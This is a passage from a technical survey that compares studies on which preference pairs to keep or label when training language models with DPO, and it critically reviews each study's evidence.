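The next experiments were meant to improve the chosen responses. Taking the best of 20 samples instead of five gave 33.6% when done for the hardest 20% of prompts and 33.2% for the hardest 40%. Using chosen responses from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model, gave 34.4% for the hardest 20% but only 26.1% for the hardest 40%.

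Xiao and colleagues conclude that the limit is the model's capacity, not low-quality chosen responses. The experiments don't quite establish this. If a model can't solve a problem, the best of 20 attempts may be as wrong as the best of five. Responses from the larger model are probably better, but they also differ from Tulu's own in style and length, and DPO can lower its loss by learning those differences instead of the content. The trained model's answers also became longer, averaging 2,659 compared with 2,101 in the paper's length measure. A cleaner test would use correct answers written in the model's own style.

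Comparing average rewards across prompts also has a theoretical problem. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula learns only the differences between responses to the same prompt, so its training doesn't fix the overall reward level for each prompt. A low average could mean only that the model tends to give low scores to responses to that type of prompt. The agreement with GPT-4o's difficulty ratings, described earlier, reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

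### A filter for bad transcriptions

In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of Selective DPO to a different kind of difficulty. They trained small models to transcribe scanned documents in Brazilian Portuguese, and used DPO to try to stop *text degeneration*, in which a model keeps repeating the same words until it reaches its output limit.

For each of 23,726 pages, they collected a reference transcription and the outputs of four models. A larger model scored all five from 0 to 1,000, and the ten possible pairs per page gave 237,260 candidates. They then applied three rules:

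- If both transcriptions score below 800, discard the pair.
- If the better one scores between 800 and 900, require a margin of at least 400.
- If the better one scores 900 or more, require a margin of at least 200.

This left 49,170 pairs, or about 21%. Where possible, the team kept outputs with endless repetition as rejected responses.

Cardoso and colleagues cite Selective DPO as the basis for the first rule, which they describe as removing excessively difficult examples. But the rule uses a judge's scores rather than held-out loss, and it removes pairs in which both responses are poor, which is closer to removing hard prompts. A pair with one excellent and one terrible transcription passes the filter even if the policy strongly favours the terrible one. The other two rules remove close pairs, so most of the filter is unrelated to how difficult a pair is for the policy.

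DPO reduced degeneration in all five models. In the best case, the rate fell from 1.61% to 0.20% of the 496 test pages, or from eight pages to one. For a Gemma model, it fell from 16.13% to 4.03%, or from 80 pages to 20. Transcription quality changed little in most cases, although one 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.819 to 0.793.

These results compare models before and after DPO. Cardoso and colleagues don't report results for a model trained on unfiltered pairs or on a random 21% of them, so the experiment doesn't test whether leaving out difficult pairs helped. The repetitive outputs among the rejected responses could account for the whole improvement.

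### Close pairs for learning to reason

In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, by contrast, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) expect close pairs to be valuable. They argue that a solution with one arithmetic slip shouldn't count as being as bad as one that makes no sense. They asked a model to solve 450 mathematics problems in eight ways, such as working backwards or checking each step, and had a 7-billion-parameter judge score every solution from 0 to 1.

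Training has two phases. The first teaches the model which approach suits a problem, by pairing the best of the eight solutions with each of the others. The second is meant to teach it to carry out an approach well, by pairing better and worse solutions that use the same approach. Some of these pairs come from asking the model to revise its own weak solutions. Mohsin and colleagues say that the second phase prioritises pairs with a margin below 0.15, so that the model learns subtle differences in reasoning.

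Training on hard pairs could plausibly help. If two solutions are identical except for one wrong step, their scores may be close, but comparing them isolates the step to correct. A pair with a wide margin may differ in so many ways that the important difference is hard to identify. However, a small margin may reflect an error by the judge. Under the paper's Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 0.15 means that the higher-scoring solution would be preferred only 54% of the time.

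The figures in the paper don't fit its description very well:

| Reward margin | Planned share of pairs | Actual share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 or more | 45% | 32.2% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 30% | 24.9% |
| Below 0.15 | 25% | 42.9% |

Close pairs were meant to be the smallest group but became the largest. Even so, the average margin was 0.244, compared with 0.15–0.20 for pairs drawn uniformly at random. The sampling shifted the data towards wider margins, so the method is not a clear example of selecting close pairs.

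An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 64.2% of the problems in one test set before training, 66.1% after the first phase and 69.8% after the second. But the main experiments don't vary the share of close pairs, so they can't show whether more or fewer would have worked better. The second phase also introduces the revised solutions, which could produce the same gain with any mix of margins.

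## Why the studies of hard examples disagree

Studies that define "hard" in the same way mostly agree. In nearly every direct comparison, pairs with small reward margins have done worse than pairs with large ones. The disagreement is mainly about pairs where the policy favors the rejected response. Two papers presented at ICLR 2026 help explain it. One removes label errors from the comparison, and the other estimates how each pair affects the model's performance on held-out preferences.

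### Close pairs with correct labels

Close pairs might be less useful because many of their labels are wrong, or because a model learns little from two responses of nearly equal quality even when the label is right. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues separated these explanations by assuming an oracle reward model, whose scores are correct by definition. They compared wide-margin pairs with close ones for training reward models, for DPO, and for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

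Wide-margin pairs consistently gave better results than close pairs, especially with smaller base models, and the advantage remained when the reward estimates were noisy. The easiest 20% of the data often matched or beat the full set. Wrong labels therefore can't be the only reason close pairs help less.

A simple linear model suggests another reason. Suppose a response's quality is a weighted sum of its features, and each training step moves the model's weights towards the features of the chosen response and away from those of the rejected one. If the two responses' features differ by the same amount overall in two pairs, but one pair has a tenth of the other's reward margin, a step on that pair moves the weights only a tenth as far in the direction that improves quality. The rest of the step trains the model on differences that don't affect quality.

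This study defines difficult pairs as those with a small reward margin, so it doesn't directly test undecided or contradicted pairs. CRPO mostly selects contradicted pairs with large reward margins, which are easy by this definition, so the result isn't evidence against CRPO.

### Close pairs under a different loss

Pang and colleagues found the same pattern with ordinary ratings. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating margin and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell as the margins shrank.

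The close pairs became useful under a different loss. Their method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on the pairs with wider margins, then fine-tunes the model to imitate the chosen responses from the 7,387 closest pairs. The second stage raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The full method scored 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO, but it did worse on Arena-Hard, 16.6% against 20.4%. Using imitation for about half of the dataset lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score to 3.8%, roughly the model's starting score.

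So the harm from close pairs depends partly on the loss. This doesn't rule out label noise as a cause, because imitation is less sensitive to wrong labels. If two responses are almost equally good, imitating the slightly worse one does little damage.

### Hard problems in reinforcement learning

Studies of GRPO also disagree, but in them a hard example is usually a problem that the model often fails to solve. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) reports gains of up to 47% from training on the hardest 10% of examples, compared with 3–15% from easy ones. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), training only on hard problems lowered the average scores of three mathematics models by 5.75, 11.24 and 1.07 points. Training on problems of medium difficulty gave scores about half a point to one point higher than training on the full dataset.

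GRPO compares responses within a group, so it learns nothing about correctness from a group in which every answer is wrong. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight answers contains both a success and a failure about 34% of the time. At a success rate of 50%, almost every group contains both. The two results could therefore both be right if the hardest 10% in one study still included problems the model sometimes solved, while the hard group in the other contained mostly problems it never solved.

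This explanation doesn't carry over directly to DPO, which updates the model on every pair, even when both responses are wrong.

### Estimating the effect of each pair

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure a pair's value without first deciding what makes it hard. They wanted to know how much the loss on a validation set would change if one pair were missing from the training data. Finding this out exactly for every pair would mean retraining the model once per pair, so they used an influence function, which estimates the effect from gradients:

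influence of pair d = ∇L_val(θ) · ∇ℓ_d(θ).

Here θ stands for the model's current parameters, L_val is the average DPO loss on the validation pairs, and ℓ_d is the loss on pair d. If the dot product is positive, a small training step on d lowers the validation loss. If it is negative, the step raises it. (The full formula also contains an inverse matrix of second derivatives, which they replace with the identity matrix because it is too expensive to compute.)

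DPO gives a contradicted pair a high weight, which makes its effect larger, whether good or bad. The usual argument for hard pairs is based only on this weight, but the influence function also depends on the direction of the update.

Zhang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They computed each pair's influence using 3,000 validation pairs, divided the training pairs into three equal groups, and continued training on each group separately. They then measured the results on 300 other pairs:

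- With the lowest-influence pairs, the test loss rose and the average policy margin fell below zero.
- With the middle group, the test loss fell steadily and the margin rose.
- With the highest-influence pairs, the test loss fell at first and then rose, although the margin kept rising.

The loss and the average margin can rise together if a few margins grow very large while others shrink. For example, two pairs that each have a policy margin of 1 have an average loss of 0.31. If the margins change to 5 and −1, the average margin doubles to 2, but the average loss rises to 0.66.

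Zhang and colleagues therefore use a *truncated influence function*, which keeps only pairs with influence between a lower and an upper cut-off. They argue that the highest scores are unreliable because the validation labels are noisy, and show that noise weakens the correlation between measured and true influence. The weaker correlation doesn't by itself justify removing the top scores, because with normally distributed errors, the pair with the highest measured influence still has the highest expected true influence.

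Another possible reason is that the formula describes one small step on one pair. Training on a group of high-influence pairs repeatedly pushes the model in similar directions, which could cause overfitting. The main evidence for truncation is the training curves from two small models.

### The two signals used in practice

Computing exact influence for the 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with the 1B model. For larger models, Zhang and colleagues use two cheaper signals. One is the implicit reward margin. The other is the *loss difference*:

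loss difference = ℓ_d(θ) − ℓ_d(θ_val),

where θ_val is a copy of the model trained on the validation set. The difference is positive if learning the validation preferences also makes pair d easier. If θ_val were a single small gradient step away from θ, the loss difference would be approximately proportional to the influence.

Early in training, influence had a correlation of 0.77 with the loss difference for the Qwen model and 0.67 with the implicit reward margin for the Llama model. Pairs with very negative policy margins therefore tended to have low influence, which is fairly direct evidence against selecting pairs just because the policy's ranking contradicts their labels. By the fifth epoch, the margin's correlation with influence had fallen to 0.06 for Llama, probably because the model had learned to fit even the bad labels.

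The selection procedure trains the policy for one epoch, scores every pair, and keeps those in the middle range on both signals. It then retrains the policy on the selected pairs for two epochs. The table shows win rates on the AlpacaEval prompts against the same model before preference training.

| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
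| All | 78.41% | 63.85% | 67.05% | 66.17% | 73.51% |
| Random subset | 75.93% | 64.12% | 64.03% | 68.16% | 76.62% |
| Widest reward margins | 83.76% | 69.35% | 70.91% | 70.83% | 80.64% |
| Middle range on both signals | 87.08% | 71.52% | 76.03% | 76.43% | 85.16% |
| Share kept in each subset | 64% | 64% | 64% | 52% | 56% |

The rule beat all the alternatives in the table for every model, although the reward-margin baseline used an old reward model with only 1.4 billion parameters. The paper's headline improvement of 13.58% is relative. For Llama, a relative gain of 11.42% across four benchmarks is about 8.8 percentage points. RS-DPO, which samples new responses, scored 74.07% on Qwen3, higher than the rule.

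For the two 8B models, nearly all the benefit of using a single signal came from the loss difference, which alone gave 84.36% for Llama and 68.10% for Qwen3. The implicit reward margin alone gave 77.25% and 63.88%, no better than using all the pairs. For these models, a pair's agreement with the other preferences seems to be a better guide to its value than its difficulty.

The validation set doesn't need to be very clean. The rule still gave Llama a win rate of 80.37% after the researchers flipped 40% of the set's labels. Because 60% of the labels were still correct, the average direction should stay the same, at roughly a fifth of its original strength.

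Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair can help one model and harm another. The selections for different models overlapped only partly, and more within the Pythia family than across families. The claim is plausible, but it rests on estimated influence rather than a direct test of harm. The paper reports no experiment that trains one model on pairs selected for another, and it doesn't show how much the selection would change if the same model were retrained with a different random seed.

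### Comparing the studies

The table compares the main studies. Its last column gives the pairs or prompts that worked best or that the method selects.

| Study | Meaning of hard | Source of labels | Selector | Trained models | Share kept | Favoured data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wibisono and colleagues | Small reward margin | Oracle reward model | Oracle reward model | Base models of different sizes | 20% | Wide reward margins |
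| Pang and colleagues | Small rating margin | Language models | None | 7B and 8B | All, with the closest 12% used for imitation | Wide rating margins for DPO |
| Deng and colleagues | Small or negative reward and policy margins | People and language models | Reward model and a 3B model | 3B to 14B | About 10% | Wide positive margins on both signals |
| Gao and colleagues | High held-out DPO loss | Language models | Models trained on half the data | 3B to 14B | 50–60% | Low loss |
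| Qi and colleagues | Small or negative implicit reward gap | People for one dataset, machines for three | DPO-trained 8B model | 2B and 8B | 10% | Lowest gaps, probably contradicted pairs |
| Huang and colleagues | Policy margin near zero | Reward model | The policy before training | 8B and 9B | 40% | Undecided pairs with wide reward margins |
| Cui and colleagues | Negative policy margin | Translation metrics | The policy before training | 1.3B and 7B | One pair per sentence | Contradicted pairs with wide reward margins |
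| Zhang and colleagues | No fixed definition | Language models | The policy after one epoch and a validation-trained copy | 0.4B to 8B | 52–64% | Middle range on both signals |
| Xiao and colleagues | Low average reward for a prompt | Reward model | The policy's samples and a reward model | 7B and 8B | 30–70% of prompts | Easier prompts |

### Different definitions

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different definitions of "hard", although the evidence for this comes mainly from comparing papers. The studies that vary only the reward or rating margin favour wide margins. Alignment potential and CRPO also favour wide reward margins, so the pairs they select are "hard" only in terms of the policy margin.

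Deng and colleagues provide a partial direct test of whether the definition of "hard" matters, because they applied several definitions to the same data. Training on pairs with margins near zero usually gave slightly worse results than training on random pairs, while training on pairs with very negative margins gave far worse results. Treating both groups as "hard" would hide this difference.

Different definitions of "hard" don't explain why Qi and colleagues disagree with Gao and colleagues, because the hardest pairs in each ranking are probably mostly contradicted. The amount of data kept may explain some of the difference. Gao and colleagues found that keeping only the easiest pairs also gave worse results, and Qi and colleagues got poor results from the hardest 5%. Both results fit Zhang and colleagues' preference for the middle range, but Qi and colleagues' successful 10% subsets still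 don't fit it well.

None of these studies has run a direct test, which would divide one dataset by both reward margin and policy margin, then train the same model on an equal number of pairs from each combination. Such a test would show whether contradicted pairs are useful when their reward margin is wide, as CRPO assumes.

### Label noise

Researchers have directly tested the role of label noise in close pairs. The oracle experiment shows that close pairs are less useful even when all the labels are correct.

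The evidence on contradicted pairs is less clear. Gao and colleagues' tests, which flipped the labels of hard pairs and corrected suspicious ones, make it unlikely that errors a reward model can detect explain the whole effect. The low-influence pairs in Zhang and colleagues' experiment are also ambiguous, because both wrong labels and correct labels that reflect unusual preferences can push the model against the validation preferences.

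Labelling pairs with an oracle reward model and selecting them by policy margin would resolve much of this disagreement, because any pair where the policy contradicted the label would be a real mistake by the policy. If training on those pairs helped, wrong labels would be the likely cause of the harm in earlier studies. If it still hurt, limited model capacity would be a better explanation.

Xiao and colleagues tried changing the reward model that ranks the prompts by difficulty and labels the pairs. With one alternative, removing the hardest 70% of prompts raised Tulu's length-controlled win rate from 36.4% to 39.5%, so the benefit isn't specific to the original reward model.

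### Model capacity

Two studies directly support the idea that larger models can use harder data. Gao and colleagues found that the best share of the data to train on rose with model size, and Wibisono and colleagues found that easy pairs had a larger advantage for small models. The pattern is more convincing because the studies define difficulty differently.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, selection helped smaller models only slightly more than larger ones, across a nearly sevenfold range of sizes. Averaged over four benchmarks, it raised the win rate by 11.0 points for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, 11.7 for the 1.4-billion one and 12.2 for the 410-million one. The share of data kept also varied.

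Model capacity doesn't explain why Qi and colleagues disagree with Gao and colleagues. Qi and colleagues got good results from hard pairs with models of 2 and 8 billion parameters, while Gao and colleagues found that hard pairs harmed models of 7 to 9 billion. If capacity were the main difference, we would expect the 2-billion-parameter model to have the most trouble with hard pairs. But that model was trained as a reward model, so the comparison is indirect.

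### A selector that differs from the trained model

A pair that one model contradicts may be easy for another, so selecting pairs with a separate model could explain why the studies disagree. But this usually seems to matter little, since changing the selector had only a small effect in experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues.

Deng and colleagues also used a small selector to choose data for larger models, but they reached the opposite conclusion to Qi and colleagues about contradicted pairs, so using a separate selector can't by itself explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues' results are a reason to test selectors more carefully, but their rule beat reward-model filtering by using different signals as well as a different model.

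### Unreliable comparisons with Selective DPO

Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers reproduce each other's methods. Gao and colleagues found that Selective DPO clearly beat ordinary DPO on Llama-3-8B. When Pang and colleagues reran it, Selective DPO had a much higher raw win rate than ordinary DPO (30.4% against 16.8%) but a slightly lower length-controlled win rate (8.9% against 9.4%). They used a newer judge, GPT-4.1, so their absolute scores aren't comparable with the original ones.

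On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their version of Selective DPO scored 3.3%, while DPO scored 19.5%. Other studies put this model at about 23% before any preference training, so the Selective DPO training run seems to have failed, which would make it an unfair test of leaving out hard pairs. Qi and colleagues' version also differed from the original, so neither comparison is good evidence against Gao and colleagues' result.

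## Choosing which pairs to label during training

Most of the rules discussed so far need a label or a reward score for every pair. When the judge is a paid annotator or an expensive model, those labels are the main cost, so active learning methods choose which pairs to label. In each round, the policy generates responses, a rule picks some of the pairs, the judge labels only those, and DPO updates the policy.

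The reward margin is unknown before a pair is labelled, so methods that need it, such as CRPO and BeeS, can't be used. The policy's implicit rewards show which response it favours and by how much, but not whether the judge will agree. The size of the policy margin, called the *gap* here, is therefore known, but its sign is not. A selection rule can use the gap to find undecided pairs, but not to tell contradicted pairs from easy ones.

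This weakens the argument for hard pairs based on DPO's gradient weight. If the gap is g and the judge disagrees with the policy with probability q, the pair's average weight is

q · σ(g) + (1 − q) · σ(−g).

This is 0.5 for an undecided pair, whichever response the judge prefers. For a pair with a large gap, it exceeds 0.5 only if q is also above 0.5, which would mean that the policy ranks such pairs less accurately than random guessing.

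### Labelling the pairs on which the policy is decided

Muldrew and colleagues nevertheless look for large gaps. Their method, active preference learning, ranks prompts by the entropy estimate described earlier, generates two responses to each of the top prompts, and ranks the pairs by gap. The gap ranking favours pairs where the policy already has high confidence about which response is better.

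For Reddit summaries, they sampled 8,192 prompts, kept the 2,048 with the highest entropy, and had GPT-4 label the 128 pairs with the largest gaps. They then retrained the model from its original weights on all the labels collected so far and repeated the process. They chose GPT-4 as the judge because it gave the same verdict twice on more than 90% of 50 test pairs, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5.

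The table gives win rates averaged over nine runs, measured against the starting model for film reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit posts. The two models each have about 0.8 billion parameters.

| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy only | Gap only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
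| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

Ranking by gap beat random choice in every row, by one to six points, with standard errors of at most 1.2 points. Entropy alone did little better than random choice. Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the gap alone, because estimating entropy adds complexity without a consistent benefit.

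They attribute the gain to pairs that the policy ranked wrongly with high confidence, and the batches chosen by gap did contain many of these. Another possible explanation is that the judge labels pairs with a large gap more reliably, because the two responses are often very different.

### Labelling undecided pairs

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) came to the opposite conclusion in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*. They began with a Llama-3-8B model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples, so its gaps were informative from the start. A reward model, PairRM, labeled the pairs in place of a human annotator.

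They sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, giving 28 possible pairs per prompt, and labelled either the pair with the smallest gap, the pair with the largest gap or a random pair. In a separate test, they took one random pair per prompt and used the gap to choose between prompts. In both tests, choosing the smallest gaps gave better AlpacaEval 2 win rates than choosing at random, and choosing the largest gaps gave worse ones. In the second test, adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps to the other 15,000 lowered the win rate, even though it meant training on more labels.

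The policy's ranking agreed with PairRM on 55% of the pairs with the smallest gap for their prompt and 63% of those with the largest. The policy therefore misranked many of the largest-gap pairs, but not enough to justify favouring them. Under the formula above, a gap of 2 and 37% disagreement give an average weight of 0.40, below the 0.50 for a pair on which the policy is undecided.

Yang and colleagues suggest that large gaps worked for Muldrew and colleagues because their models had no earlier preference training and very few labels. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) give a similar explanation for why the large-gap rule did well on Llama-2-7B in the first round but badly in later ones, and worse than random choice overall. Early on, the policy is often confidently wrong, so the judge's labels correct it. Later, it is usually right about pairs with large gaps, and the labels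 only confirm what it has learned. This can't explain a lead in the very first round, when every gap is zero. The film reviews in the earlier table fit this pattern, since the gap rule's lead shrank from six points to two, but the summaries don't.

Yang and colleagues also ran three rounds of training, with 10,000 new prompts and 5,000 labels per round. The model improved in all three rounds when they labeled the pairs with the smallest gaps, but when they chose pairs at random, it improved for a round or two and then got worse.

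They then varied how they spread 30,000 prompts over the three rounds. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate was 13.5% with the most prompts in the first round, 13.1% with an even split and 12.1% with the most in the last round. With PairRM as the judge, it was 19.4%, 19.6% and 19.1%. They advise labelling more pairs early, because the quality of later responses depends on the policy trained on the earlier labels. That reasoning is plausible, but these differences are weak evidence for it, since a win rate of 13% on AlpacaEval 2 has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

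The study treats every label as equally expensive. Human annotators might take longer over undecided pairs or disagree about them more often, and an experiment that uses a reward model as the judge would not show this.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* also asks the judge to label only the pairs the model is undecided about. For pairs with large gaps, it uses the model's own ranking, as described earlier. It reports matching ordinary DPO with about half as many queries.

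A theoretical argument also supports labelling near-ties, but it concerns reward models. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, consider a learner that must predict the preferred response in every pair. If its estimate of a reward margin is 3 ± 2, the whole range is above zero, so the better response is already clear and another label would be wasted. A label is more useful when the estimate is 0.2 ± 0.5, because the margin could still be positive or negative, even though the uncertainty is much smaller. They therefore weigh the uncertainty of each estimate against its distance from zero.

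This goal counts a mistake between two nearly equal responses as much as a mistake between a good response and a terrible one. The second mistake matters far more for a policy that has to write good responses, so the theory is a weaker argument for labelling near-ties in DPO than in reward modelling.

### When random choice does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, April 2026) tests active preference learning on newer models. It compares the full method of Muldrew and colleagues, with both the entropy and the gap ranking, against random choice at the same number of labels. It uses label budgets of up to thousands of pairs, while the original experiments stopped at 768.

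The models were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, each fine-tuned on a dataset's preferred responses before DPO. The tasks were harmlessness and helpfulness (Anthropic's HH dataset) and general instruction following (UltraFeedback), with 10,000 examples per task.

Oh and colleagues deliberately included judges of very different quality. DeBERTa is a weak reward model, Skywork is a strong one, and Beaver specialises in safety. They also used GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and the standard GPT-5. The same judge labelled the training pairs and compared the trained model with its starting point. They ran 27 combinations of task, judge and model, with three random seeds for each selection method. The table counts how often each method had the higher average win rate.

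| Judge | Combinations | Active selection higher | Random choice higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Skywork | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Beaver | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection offers little or no benefit, but with the GPT-5 judges it did worse than random choice in all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 points. On UltraFeedback, random choice raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate against its starting point to between 53% and 58%, while active selection left it between 49% and 52%, hardly any improvement.

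Active selection also took 20.2 times as long as random choice. A cycle of generating responses, choosing pairs and updating the policy took 180.93 seconds on an Nvidia H200, compared with 8.95 seconds for random choice. The extra time goes into generating more candidates and computing their entropy and gaps. Three minutes of computation could still be worthwhile if it saved enough expert labels, so the case against the method depends mainly on the win rates.

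#### Runs that lost general ability

Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and found that a rising win rate sometimes came with a loss of general ability. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver as the judge, the win rate rose above 70% even though the model had stopped answering by step 500, when the average length of 16 sampled responses had fallen from 206 characters to zero.

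Active selection seemed to prevent such failures for Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. With Beaver as the judge, average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points with random selection but rose by 0.1 with active selection. With DeBERTa as the judge, it fell by 12.4 points with random selection and by 0.4 with active selection.

These averages come from only three runs and vary enormously between them. The standard deviation for random choice with Beaver was 15.9 points, which is what one would see if a single run lost about 28 points and the other two almost nothing. On UltraFeedback, the protection disappeared:

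| Judge | Model | Accuracy change, random choice | Accuracy change, active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | −10.4 | −0.7 |
| Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | −9.4 | −9.5 |
| Skywork | Gemma-2B | −9.6 | −9.4 |

Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with active selection. Active selection may make such large drops somewhat less likely, but with so few of them, the difference could easily be due to chance.

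#### What the negative result covers

Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection adds little because modern models already have strong abilities from pretraining, and because any sample of the policy's own responses is informative. They don't test this explanation directly. Large gaps may also be the wrong thing to look for once a policy has had some preference training, as the results of Yang and colleagues suggest. Running the same experiments with an added rule that picks the smallest gaps would help separate the two explanations.

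The study tested only one active rule and no model larger than 7 billion parameters. Oh and colleagues acknowledge both limits and mention rules that select diverse examples as an obvious next step. Several active versions of DPO use such rules.

### Looking for unfamiliar pairs

Ranking by gap alone can fill a batch with near-copies of the same comparison. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid this by estimating how much each new label would add to the labels already collected. They treat the policy as a linear model on top of its last layer, so that each pair has a feature vector φ, the difference between the features of its two responses. If p is the policy's predicted probability that the judge will prefer the first response, labelling the pair adds

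β² · p(1 − p) · φφᵀ

to a matrix H that records what the labels cover. The rule picks the pair that increases the determinant of H the most, a criterion that statisticians call D-optimal design. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an undecided pair and 0.10 at a gap of 2, so the rule favours undecided pairs, but it also favours pairs whose features point in directions that earlier pairs did not cover.

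Kveton and colleagues prove that the policy's errors shrink as labels accumulate, assuming the policy is linear in fixed features. When pairs already have labels, the same rule can pick a subset of them to save computation.

ActiveDPO replaces the last-layer features with gradients, which describe how training on a pair would change the model. Lin and colleagues compute the gradients for small adapter matrices, compress each one to 8,192 numbers and scale it to length one. A pair scores high if its gradient points in a direction that previously labeled pairs did not cover. The score does not include the size of the gap, so it selects almost purely for diversity.

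In each round, Lin and colleagues labelled 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs. On Reddit summaries and WebGPT questions, ActiveDPO earned higher average rewards than random selection with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B. But the same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results, and experiments by Oh and colleagues show how misleading this can be. Lin and colleagues also note that selection methods tend to perform more similarly on larger models.

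They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different datasets and trained both resulting models on the same three sets of preference pairs. The set that worked best for one model worked worst for the other. The influence estimates discussed earlier also suggest that a pair's usefulness depends on the model, but this evidence is more direct.

### Estimating where the judge will disagree

ActiveDPO's lead did not hold up in a later comparison. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, published in November, trained models on several objectives at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, with a separate label for each. Every method received 300 labels per round for six rounds. These are the average rewards on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with labels for both of those objectives:

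| Model | Random choice | ActiveDPO | APO | OGC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.37 | 8.56 | 8.61 | 10.72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.27 | 5.46 | 7.87 | 8.71 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.42 | 9.31 | 8.98 | 9.66 |

APO, an older method, selects pairs with uncertain features. Vu and colleagues propose OGC-DPO. Across three datasets and three models, ActiveDPO beat random selection in only one of nine settings, by 0.04. However, ActiveDPO was designed for a single objective, so this isn't an ideal test of it.

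OGC-DPO is based on the average DPO update over the two possible labels. If the policy gives the first response a probability p of being preferred and the true probability is p*, the average update is proportional to p − p*. A pair with p near 0.5 is therefore worth labelling if the judge would clearly favour one response, but not if p* is also near 0.5. A pair with p = 0.9 is worth labelling if the judge would probably prefer the second response.

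Since p* is unknown, Vu and colleagues train a small adapter for each objective to predict the judge's preferences from the labels collected so far. They choose the first round of pairs at random, because the adapters have no labels to learn from yet. After that, they score each pair for each objective by multiplying |p − p*| by a measure of how unfamiliar the gradient is.

OGC-DPO had the highest average reward in all nine settings, including those with the 9-billion-parameter model, which is larger than any Oh and colleagues tested. Its lead over random choice was 0.24 to 1.35 on PKU-SafeRLHF, but only 0.09 to 0.65 on the other two datasets, where rewards were between 67 and 81. The reported standard deviations come from repeating the evaluation rather than the training, so the smaller leads could disappear if the models were retrained.

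### Predicting the reward margin

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) reports much larger gains over random choice. Its method predicts the reward margin of unlabeled pairs and selects for labeling those where the margin is likely to be wide, without using the policy's own probabilities.

The responses to each prompt come from 30 open-weight models. A reward model, retrained as labels arrive, gives every response an estimated score and an uncertainty range. One new rule, DeltaUCB, picks the pair whose margin would be widest if the better response were at the top of its range and the worse one at the bottom. Another, DRTS, draws random scores from the ranges and pairs a response that scores high with one that scores low. InfoMax, an existing method, instead picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain.

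They used the labelled pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the improvement in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for the DPO model and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

| Selection rule | DPO model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| DRTS | +12.7 | +31.2 |
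| DeltaUCB | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| 32B model against 0.6B model | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.8 points for DPO and 2 points for reward models as significant. By that standard, DRTS and DeltaUCB clearly beat random selection on both. With either method, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better DPO models than 60,000 random pairs. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes produced worse DPO models than random selection but did not harm the reward model, which is consistent with the difference between the two goals.

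These results don't contradict those of Oh and colleagues, because the candidate pools are so different. Thirty models of different sizes produce responses of very uneven quality, so some pairs have wide margins that random selection will often miss. When all the responses come from one policy, fewer pairs have wide margins.

The method in the last row of the table needs no labels from a judge. It always takes the response of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model as chosen and that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one as rejected. With DPO, this fixed rule did slightly better than both active methods, mostly because of its score on AlpacaEval 2, so it is unclear how much active learning contributes. The rule was much less useful for training a reward model, and its advantage disappeared when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two other preference losses, IPO and SimPO.

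## How much data and computation selection saves

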